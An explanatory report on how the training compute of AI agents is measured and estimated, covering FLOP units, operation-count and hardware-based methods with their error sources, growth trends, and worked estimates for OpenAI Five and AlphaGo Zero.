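# Training compute for AI agents: what the figures measure and what they say about the compute required

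## How an agent is trained and where the computation goes

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model. An AI agent is a model that acts step by step, for example in a video game, in a simulated world or with software tools. Developers and analysts describe large training runs for agents in arithmetic operations, chips, days, dollars and years of simulated play. These units measure different things, and years of simulated play do not measure computation.

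People often study training compute because computing power is easier to quantify than algorithms or data, the other two things AI progress depends on. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of well-known training runs, gives this reason and looks at the compute used to train a single model, since this is more likely to track how powerful the model is than the speed of one chip or the capacity of a data centre. Calculating this figure still involves choices about what to include, which are hard to follow without some idea of what the machines do during training.

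### One turn of the training cycle

Many agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent receives information about its environment (an observation), takes an action, and sometimes receives a numerical score (the reward). Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward in the long run. A neural network, called the policy, computes the actions through a long series of multiplications and additions that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights.

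Suppose the task is a video game. Many copies of the game run at once, each with its own match. In each copy, the game program works out the current state and sends an observation to the network. The network turns the observation into a probability for each possible action, the system draws one action from these probabilities, and the game moves on by one timestep. A timestep is the interval between one decision and the next, and it can be longer than a frame. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 timesteps in a 45-minute match (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A complete match is an episode. A rollout is the record of observations, actions and rewards kept for training, and it may cover all or part of an episode.

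The rollouts go to another part of the system, which checks whether each action led to more or less reward than the network had predicted. From this it computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would make the better actions more likely. The system computes gradients over a batch, a large set of timesteps that it processes together, and then changes all the weights by a small amount. The new weights go back to the machines that choose the actions, and the cycle repeats with a slightly different policy. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for large training runs, estimates that a strong policy takes millions to billions of rollouts. Played one after another, they would take hundreds or thousands of years, which is why many copies of the game run side by side.

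Game-playing agents may use self-play, tree search, or both. In self-play, the agent plays against the current or an older version of its own network, so its opponent improves as it does and training can proceed without records of human games. In tree search, the program tries many possible continuations before choosing a move and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. One move may therefore take many runs of the network, while an agent without search needs one. OpenAI Five learned by self-play and did not use search.

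### Simulation, generation and optimization

The cycle uses computation for three tasks, which Mei and colleagues call environment simulation, policy inference and training. Simulation compute runs the game or other environment, which includes moving the characters, applying the rules and working out who can see what. Generation compute runs the network, along with any search, to produce the rollouts. Optimization compute calculates gradients and updates the weights.

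Simulation usually runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. A CPU contains several cores that can each follow separate instructions, so people who describe a simulation tend to count cores. Generation and optimization consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that run at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that GPUs (graphics processing units, originally built for drawing images) are much better than CPUs at such parallel work. TPUs (tensor processing units), Google's chips for neural networks, do the same job. A description of a training run may therefore list two very different kinds of hardware, whose counts can't sensibly be added together. For example, NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five was training on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU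 cores in June 2018.

This division of labour is common but has exceptions. A CPU can run a small network to choose actions. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents one design in which the CPU runs the environment while some TPU cores choose actions and the rest train the network, and another in which the environment also runs on the TPU. *The Architectural Implications of Distributed Reinforcement Learning on CPU-GPU Systems* (2020) mentions physics simulations that run on GPUs, but says the vast majority of environments run on CPUs. The number of TPUs and days used in a run therefore doesn't show how much of the TPUs' work, if any, went to running the environment, choosing actions or training the network.

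The simplest programs alternate between simulating and choosing actions, and training, so much of the hardware is idle at any moment. Larger systems simulate, choose actions and train at the same time, usually on separate machines, and technical papers now use standard names for the parts. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (2024), a survey, lists the actor, which interacts with the environment; the learner, which computes gradients; the parameter server, which holds the latest weights for the other parts; and, in some methods, a replay memory, which stores old experience for repeated use.

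Because the actors and the learner work in parallel, the weights the actors play with are already slightly out of date when their rollouts reach the learner. In small-scale tests on the early part of training, Berner and colleagues found that a delay equivalent to a few minutes, in an experiment that lasted months, slowed learning significantly. The learner does the same arithmetic on old data as on fresh data, but the agent improves less, so two runs with the same total number of operations can produce agents of quite different skill.

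### The units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum, and this multiply-add usually counts as two FLOP. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, warns that some measuring software counts a multiply-add as one operation because the chip carries it out as a single instruction. Comparing figures without checking which convention each uses can therefore introduce a factor-of-two error.

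FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The spellings used in the literature are easy to confuse. OpenAI, for example, mostly writes FLOPs for an amount and FLOPS for a rate, which differ only in the capital S.

Large runs involve so many operations that researchers often use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the number of operations that a machine performs in one day at a steady 10^15 operations per second. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the conversion:

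1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 24 × 3600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

Epoch AI rounds this to 10^20, which is about 16% too high but close enough for rough estimates. The unit measures an amount of computation, which need not take a day. A machine that sustains 24 petaflop/s performs one petaflop/s-day of computation in an hour. The unit is still used, often written "PF-day", as in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

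Manufacturers publish a peak rate for each chip in FLOP/s, but real training runs fall short of it because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some work does not divide evenly among them. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a run achieves in useful operations. Epoch AI measured utilization between 0.3 and 0.75 for most of the networks it tested. OpenAI assumed 0.33 for GPUs and 0.17 for CPUs where it had no better information.

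A hypothetical chip with a peak rate of 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilization of 40% performs 4 × 10^13 useful operations per second. Together, 25 such chips perform 10^15 per second, so they complete one petaflop/s-day every day. At 20% utilization, the same chips would need two days and twice as many chip-hours, since a chip-hour is one GPU or TPU in use for one hour, regardless of how much computation it performs.

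### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is one run through the network from input to output. Choosing an action takes only a forward pass. Optimization takes a forward pass followed by a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how much each weight contributed to the result. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and Epoch AI shows why by counting the operations in each layer.

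A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, one for each input-output pair. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs about 2 million FLOP. The backward pass computes two gradients: one for the layer's weights, which is used to update them, and one for its inputs, which the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. Each gradient takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. The backward pass therefore needs about 4 million FLOP, and the full training step about 6 million, three times the forward pass alone.

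For a network with N weights, each of which enters the calculation once per input, the general rule follows:

- forward pass: about 2N FLOP
- backward pass: about 4N FLOP
- both together: about 6N FLOP

Kaplan and colleagues estimate the compute used to train a language model as 6N operations per token (a word or a piece of a word), leaving out some smaller terms.

The ratio of two to one is a good approximation, but it doesn't hold everywhere. The first layer has no layer before it, so it can skip the gradient for its inputs, and its ratio is one to one. Updating the weights also takes a few operations per weight. Because this happens once per batch, these operations are negligible in a large batch, but in a very small one the ratio can approach three to one. Epoch AI expects values close to two to one for deep networks with large batches, and its measurements agreed, although it warns that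 the measuring software made errors. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises the total from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. Leaving out the repeated pass therefore makes the figure a quarter lower.

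For an agent, the rule gives a rough comparison of generation and optimization. If the network chooses each action with one forward pass and later learns from that timestep once, optimization takes three times as much arithmetic as generation. Optimization's share grows if the network learns from each timestep several times, while tree search increases generation's share, perhaps by a great deal. Simulation is not counted in this ratio because the game program is not part of the network.

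### How a language-model agent differs

OpenAI Five started from random weights, but an agent built on a language model starts reinforcement learning with a network that can already read and write, because its developers have pretrained it on a large body of text. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a passage, and the system adjusts the weights according to how well the prediction matched the actual token. The text already exists, so the system doesn't need to simulate an environment or generate rollouts. Nearly all the arithmetic is in forward and backward passes over the text, so multiplying 6N operations per token by the number of tokens gives a fair estimate of the total.

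Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, on tasks such as repairing a program or finding an answer on the web. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a typical loop: the model writes text, other software carries out any tool call in that text, the result goes back to the model, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. A fixed rule or a second language model then scores the rollout. Computation still happens in the same three places, with tools instead of a game, but the time can be split unevenly among them. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) notes that a tool call can hold up a rollout for seconds. In one software-repair experiment in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training did. Some of that time was spent waiting, so the percentage does not give the rollouts' share of operations. The tools may also run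 on other machines. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the agents act on a cluster separate from the GPUs that run and train the model, so a count of those GPUs leaves out the environment's computation.

### Questions to put to a figure

A total in FLOP may cover optimization alone or generation as well, and it rarely gives any information about simulation. Converting a number of chips into a number of operations requires the chip model, the hours and the utilization, and Epoch AI remarks that authors omit even the GPU model more often than one might expect. Converting years of play requires different information, such as the size of the network and how many times it ran in each second of the game.

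A figure for training compute depends on the period it covers. Such figures usually cover only the final version of a system and exclude trial runs, failed runs and earlier versions, even when the final version could not have existed without them. For a language-model agent, the period might include only the reinforcement learning or might go back to the start of pretraining.

Training has no natural end. Developers stop when the agent is good enough for their purpose, or when the money or time runs out. Stopping earlier would have used less compute and probably produced a weaker agent, so a compute figure needs to be given with a result, such as a win against a particular opponent or a score on a particular test. Even then, the figure measures only the compute used in one run, and a different run might have reached the same result with less.

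## Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers rarely publish a total in FLOP, so most figures for training compute are estimates. Analysts either count the operations a network needs or work from the speed of the chips and how long they ran. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) used both methods for training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of more than 3,700 models, describes the same two methods. The methods need different information, so the choice usually depends on what the developer has disclosed.

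### Counting operations

The operation count multiplies the arithmetic for one example by the number of examples:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

An example is one item the network learns from, such as an image or a token, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The factor of three covers the forward and backward passes.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs. One forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, or 1.5 billion FLOP:

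1.5 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, presumably because it rounded the inputs only for publication.

For a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, the rule of 6N FLOP per token applies, with N as the number of parameters (roughly, weights). The formula then becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

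This shortcut is convenient but inexact, as the original transformer shows. Its developers trained the translation model on about 7.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and estimated 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass and 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP for the whole run. The shortcut with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, over a third more. About 62 million of those parameters are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

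Mixture-of-experts transformers need a different correction because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Epoch AI therefore counts only the active experts. If a tenth of a model's parameters are active for each token, using the full parameter count makes the estimate ten times too high.

### An Atari agent

OpenAI's analysis also includes DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Its network is tiny by current standards. OpenAI counts 1.23 million multiply-adds in the first layer and 0.66 million in each of the next two, about 2.55 million in all. The first layer is convolutional, which means that it applies the same weights at many positions in the picture. It uses each of its 3,072 weights at 400 positions. Counting two FLOP per weight would leave out nearly all of this layer's computation, so for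 such networks the analyst has to count connections instead.

DQN made 5 million updates to its weights, each from a batch of 32 timesteps. The calculation is:

2.5 × 10^6 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 32 × 5 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

OpenAI's published result is slightly lower, at 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP or 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of its figure for AlexNet.

This entry counts only the gradient updates, so it is an estimate of what this report calls optimization compute. It leaves out the forward passes that chose the agent's actions and the compute used to run the Atari games. Leaving out the forward passes probably makes little difference here. If the agent chose one action per update, that would take one forward pass, while the update takes the equivalent of 96 (32 timesteps, three passes each), so the omission would be about 1%. For AlphaGo Zero, which ran its network many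 times to choose a single move, counting only the updates would leave out far more.

### Working from the hardware

The second formula needs no knowledge of the network:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card has a peak rate of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33%:

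2 × 5.5 × 86,400 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI states this as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% above its operation count.

An estimate can sometimes start from a single disclosed number. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its picture-generating model Image GPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the equivalent of one NVIDIA V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak rate is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and that utilization was 30%. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, but the number format and the utilization are guesses.

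Where a developer had disclosed enough, OpenAI did the calculation both ways as a check. The results, in petaflop/s-days, were:

| Model | Operation count | Hardware estimate | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

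Epoch AI made a similar comparison for a few models and found that the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This agreement is reassuring, but it depends partly on good information about utilization. For DeepSpeech2, OpenAI used a utilization of 50% instead of its usual 33%. With 33%, the hardware estimate would have been 0.16, about half the operation count.

The two methods may disagree for an agent because they cover different work. The hardware estimate includes everything the listed chips did during training, so it covers both choosing actions and updating weights if the same chips did both. An operation count covers only the passes that the analyst includes. AlexNet trained on a fixed set of images, so the methods' agreement on it is weak evidence that they would agree on DQN.

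### Sources of error

Epoch AI prefers the operation count when it has enough information for one, mainly because utilization is hard to guess. It puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%, but some reported values fall outside that range, and its older guide lists 25% for the language model GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Default assumptions have also changed. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10% for its dataset, which gives a third of the compute that 30% would give for the same chips and hours. When Epoch AI looked for a trend in utilization, it had estimates for only 22 models. Reinforcement learning on language models usually runs at lower utilization than pretraining, so a default taken from pretraining usually makes the compute estimate too high.

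The number format can matter more than utilization. Chips work faster on numbers stored in 16 bits than on numbers stored in 32, and manufacturers publish a separate peak rate for each format. For the chips in a sample of papers, Epoch AI calculated average peak rates for 2018 of 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 32 bits and 1.1 × 10^14 at 16 bits, almost twelve times as high. Many papers don't mention the format. When it is unclear, the guide recommends assuming 32 bits, except for large models from companies. Epoch AI's later analysis of growth trends instead assumes the 16-bit rate whenever the chip supports it. The two approaches could therefore give very different totals for the same university project.

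Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one FLOP each, so even a correct total does not show which number format was used. Some data sheets also list a higher rate that assumes many of the numbers are zero. This rate does not apply to ordinary training, and an analyst who uses it will overestimate the compute.

Counting each multiply-add as two operations can cause errors when figures are labeled loosely. In the DQN entry, OpenAI labels the 2.5 million multiply-adds "MFLOPs" and multiplies by two later in the same line. A reader who took the label literally and left out the factor of two would get half the right answer. The result would also be half of any hardware estimate, because chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations when they state peak rates.

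A chip is also easy to confuse with the board that carries it. NVIDIA's K80 is one board with two GPUs. OpenAI estimated 5.0 petaflop/s-days for Xception, an image-recognition network, by counting 60 "K80 GPU's" at 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, roughly the rate of a whole board. If the developers were counting the GPUs separately, they had only 30 boards and the figure should be 2.5. Google's TPUs pose a similar problem because some papers count chips and others count the cores inside them.

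When a training run recomputes activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) to save memory, its utilization can be measured in two ways. Model FLOP utilization, the sense used here, counts only useful operations and leaves out the repeated forward pass, while hardware FLOP utilization includes it. A run that repeats every forward pass does the work of four forward passes instead of three, so a hardware utilization of 40% corresponds to a model utilization of 30%. An analyst who puts the 40% into the hardware formula will get a total one third higher than the operation count. Both figures are correct, but the higher one includes the repeated forward passes. DataHub, which hosts a copy of Epoch AI's data, lists hardware FLOP utilization in a separate field.

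Formulas can also be wrong. For a convolutional layer, Epoch AI lists a forward pass as 2 × H² × W² × C × D / S² FLOP, where H and W are the height and width of the picture, C is the number of colour channels, D is the number of filters (sets of weights) and S is the step between filter positions. A convolutional layer connects each output only to a small patch of the picture, but this formula counts connections to every point. For DQN's first layer it gives about 3 × 10^8 FLOP, 120 times what OpenAI's count implies. The table in Epoch AI's older guide has the correct formula, 2 × K² × C × H × W × D / S², where K is the width of the patch.

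### Margins of error

OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two to three for systems since 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones. Epoch AI grades its entries and gives each grade a 90% confidence interval:

- Confident: within a factor of 3
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of 31

Each factor applies in both directions, so a Likely estimate of 10^25 FLOP means a range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, where the top is 100 times the bottom.

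An entry usually keeps the Confident grade if only utilization has to be guessed, because the plausible range for language models is narrow. An unreported number format can lower the grade. Developers trained MedBERT, a model for medical records, for a week on one V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's fast 16-bit circuits. Epoch AI says this could change the result by a factor of four, and uses the case as an example of an estimate dropping from Confident to Likely. Estimates that rest on a credible range for unreported hardware or training time usually count as Speculative.

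The grade applies to a model's entire entry, which may include parameter count and dataset size as well as compute, and it reflects the least certain of these figures. A model can therefore have a poor grade even if its compute is well known.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither the network nor the hardware, analysts sometimes estimate compute from how well the model performs. Language models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute was known. For a model with unknown compute, it used each curve to find the compute that matched the model's score, then took the median over all the benchmarks. This method gave estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 ×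 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, where the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, where the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

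These are decent results for a method that uses no information about the training run, but they depend on the unknown model being about as efficient as the models behind the curve. If a developer gets the same score with half the compute, the estimate will be twice the true figure. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and had probably benefited from better training methods. The estimate is closer to the compute the reference models would have needed for those scores than to a measurement of what the developer used.

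For the same reason, these estimates can't show how scores depend on compute. Suppose a researcher plots GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to measure how much scores rise with a tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI derived that figure from an assumed relationship between compute and scores, so the point will lie close to the assumed curve however much compute OpenAI used. More such points would make the relationship look firmer without adding evidence for it. They would also hide improvements in efficiency, which appear as models that score above the curve. Epoch AI says to exclude these estimates from such analyses, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

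The method is of little use for game-playing agents, because their developers report wins against particular opponents rather than scores on shared question sets. It also fails for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores depend on the compute used to answer as well as on training, so Epoch AI did not use the curves for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

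### Estimates for the models of 2026

Because of those limits, analysts can say little about the leading closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's flagship model of September 2026, includes dozens of benchmark scores but not the number of parameters, training tokens or chips. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, confirms that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. Analysts would have to guess most of the inputs to use either formula, and there appears to be no public estimate with a stated confidence grade.

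The largest training run for which Epoch AI gave a figure in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Epoch AI put the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure extrapolated from an earlier model. In a separate analysis, it estimated that the training took 246 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, based on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. The H100 has a 16-bit peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at full speed those hours would yield 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Together, the estimates imply a utilization of about 56%, which is higher than Epoch AI considers typical. Part of the run may have used a faster 8-bit format, or the two estimates may rest on different assumptions.

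Developers who release their models' weights tend to disclose more. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, DeepSeek reports pretraining its V4 Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the transformer formula, that would take at least 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP for every 10 billion active parameters. Such an estimate can be fairly precise for pretraining, but it leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed.

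For the closed companies, some of the best recent estimates are of total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. This capacity covers research, training and serving customers. Estimating the training compute of a single model from it would require knowing what share of the chips trained the model and for how long.

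### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's 2018 analysis is best known for finding that the compute used in the largest training runs increased 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.4 months. That estimate was based on only about 15 systems. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2022 with more than 120 systems, it found a doubling time closer to six months.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Over eight years, that rate multiplies compute by about 400,000, while the 2018 rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, would have multiplied it by about 300 million.

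Growth rates for training compute also depend on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports 4.4-fold growth per year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds. For models that were among the ten largest when they came out, Epoch AI found 4.2-fold growth per year from 2018 onwards. Using the factors of the hardware formula to break down this growth, it found that the number of chips per run grew 1.7-fold per year, training time 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Utilization grew perhaps 1.1-fold per year, but Epoch AI left this out of the main result because the evidence was so thin.

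None of these rates can predict the training compute of a particular model. For example, Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more of its effort into the training after pretraining and could not yet scale that stage up as far.

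## Which operations are counted: updates, self-play and search

Both estimation methods produce a number of operations, but the analyst must decide which operations to count. For an agent, the main choice is whether to count the computation used to play the games it learns from. The published figures for OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero differ in how this computation is counted, and the choice determines which system appears to have used more compute overall.

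### OpenAI Five: updates only

Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's training compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it beat the Dota 2 world champions on 13 April 2019, and at 820 ± 50 when they turned it off nine days later. The first figure is about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures include only the GPU compute used for optimization.

To get these totals, the developers divided the run into segments, starting a new one whenever they changed the batch size or made a major change to the game or the network. For each segment, they multiplied the number of gradient steps by the number of GPUs and by the operations per step on each GPU, which they measured with a software tool. The tool's count included some work the agent didn't need, such as logging and a part of the network that predicted the chance of winning, but left out anything the optimizer machines did on their CPUs. Berner and colleagues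 guessed that these ambiguities came to about 5%, and that their simplified record of crashes and restarts added at most another 5%.

The 6N rule gives a rough check on the published figure of 770 petaflop/s-days. By 5 April 2019 the run had completed 220,076 iterations of 32 gradient steps each. The network had about 43.5 million parameters for the first 91,471 iterations and about 157 million after that. Five copies of it, one for each hero on the team, processed every timestep. The total is about 270 petaflop/s-days with batches of 1 million timesteps and about 800 with batches of 3 million. The actual batch size varied between these values, so the published figure is plausible, though near the top of the range. Leaving out the factor of five for the copies would give at most 160.

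Updating the weights (optimization) accounted for only about 30% of the money spent on the run. Another 30% went on GPUs that ran forward passes to choose actions, 30% on CPUs that ran the games, and 10% on overhead, such as the machines that coordinated the system and rated successive versions of the agent. Berner and colleagues counted only optimization so that readers could compare their figure with those in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, but they warn that optimization is "a relatively small portion of the total compute budget".

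The 30% is a share of dollars, and a dollar spent on CPUs, or on GPUs that are often idle, buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a busy optimizer. Dividing 770 by 0.3, which gives about 2,600 petaflop/s-days, would therefore overstate the compute used in the whole run.

A better estimate of generation compute uses the number of times the learner trained on each timestep. The target for this sample reuse was about 1, so the optimizers would consume data about as fast as the game machines produced it. At that rate, optimization takes three times as much arithmetic as generation, so generation compute would be a third of the 770 petaflop/s-days used for optimization, or about 260. In 20% of the games, the current network played against an older version of itself. If the learner didn't train on the older version's moves, a tenth of the forward passes produced no training data, and the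 estimate rises to about 285. Either way, generation and optimization together took a little over 1,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

By this estimate, the GPUs that chose actions cost as much as the optimizers but performed only about a third as many operations. One likely reason is that they processed observations in batches of about 60, which is small for a GPU.

The computation used to run the games is harder to express in FLOP. Dota 2 consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of ordinary program code, and much of what a CPU does when it runs such code is not floating-point arithmetic. The agent's developers reduced this computation by giving the network lists of numbers instead of pictures of the screen. They say that drawing every frame would have multiplied the project's computing needs many times over. The 770 figure would not have included that extra computation.

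Another reason Berner and colleagues advise taking the total "with a large grain of salt" is that it counts only training since they last started again from random weights, and leaves out earlier training, small experiments and false starts. They say this warning does not apply to the agent they later retrained from scratch.

### AlphaGo Zero: 1,600 evaluations for one move

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, also learned by self-play from random weights, but it searched before every move. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations through many "simulations", which are steps of the search and unrelated to simulation compute. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position with one forward pass, which gives a probability for each possible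 move and an estimate of who will win. The search then uses the result to update its assessment of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the network to predict these frequencies and the winner of the game.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe two training runs. A 20-block network trained for three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A 40-block network trained for 40 days and became the strongest version. The inputs for the longer run are:

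| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 29 million | Reported |
| Moves per game | 211 | Assumed |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | Reported for self-play in general |
| Training batches | 3.1 million, of 2,048 positions each | Reported |
| Main body of the network | 79 convolutional layers | Reported |

A residual block contains two convolutional layers. The "40-block" network has one opening convolutional layer followed by 39 residual blocks, which makes 79 layers. After the first, each layer applies 256 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch of 256 channels, at all 361 points of the board:

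3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361 ≈ 2.13 × 10^8 multiply-adds

The 78 layers of this kind take 1.66 × 10^10 multiply-adds. The opening layer and the output layers add about 0.1%, so a forward pass takes about 3.32 × 10^10 FLOP. The 2N rule fails here, as it did for DQN, because the network uses nearly every weight 361 times in each pass.

Self-play search and gradient updates then come to:

- search: 29 × 10^6 games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.32 × 10^10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP
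- updates: 3.1 × 10^6 batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.32 × 10^10 ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Search took about 3,800 petaflop/s-days and learning took about 7.3, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. The self-play games contained about 6.1 billion moves and the learner processed about 6.3 billion positions, so it used each position about once on average. Choosing a move took 1,600 forward passes, and learning from it took the equivalent of three.

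Self-play also takes far longer than the training updates on a real chip. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on one consumer graphics card. A self-play move took 9.3 seconds. Assuming 200 moves per game, he calculated that one card would need about 1,700 years to play 29 million games. The same card could train on 128 positions per second, so all 3.1 million batches would take about a year and a half. The ratio in time is about 1,100 to one, which is wider than the ratio in operations, probably because the card ran less efficiently on the search's batches of eight positions than on training batches of 32.

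### How firm the AlphaGo Zero inputs are

The least certain input is the length of a game, for which Silver and colleagues give no average. The figure of 211 moves comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). Pascutto assumed about 200, and a web analysis titled *AlphaGo Zero* uses an assumed length of 250. Berner and colleagues, who compare Dota 2 with older games, give 150 moves for Go in general. The search total is proportional to game length, so it could range from 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP at 150 moves to 3.9 × 10^23 at 250.

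Early resignation makes the average game length harder to estimate. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that were clearly lost, to save computation. In 10% of games, the developers turned resignation off to check how often the program would have given up a game it could have won. If resigned games lasted 180 moves and games played to the end lasted 300, the average would be 192 moves, which is 36% below the 300 for playing every game out but only 9% below the assumed 211. If the 211 already reflects games that end in resignation, it needs no further correction. Games from the first hours of training, when the program played almost at random, may have been much longer, up to the limit of 722 moves.

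The figure of 1,600 simulations per search is also somewhat uncertain. Silver and colleagues report it for the three-day run and in their general description of self-play, but not separately for the 40-day run. They also report that a search takes about 0.4 seconds. The larger network needs about twice the arithmetic per evaluation. If DeepMind kept the search time fixed on the same hardware, each search would have had about 800 simulations, and the total would be about half as large.

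AlphaGo Zero also kept part of its search tree from one move to the next. After playing a move, it discarded the branches for the other moves and began the next search with what remained. If every search added 1,600 new simulations to this inherited tree, reuse made the play stronger but saved no computation. If the program instead stopped once inherited and new simulations totalled 1,600, reuse could save a lot of computation. For example, if the chosen move had received half of the previous search's visits, about 800 simulations would carry over and about 800 would remain to be run. The paper gives 1,600 simulations for each search, which fits the first reading better.

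Simulations that reached the end of a game didn't need the network, because the rules determined the result. The 40-day run also used a transposition table, which recognizes positions the search has already reached through a different order of moves, so the program may not have needed to evaluate them again. These savings are hard to quantify.

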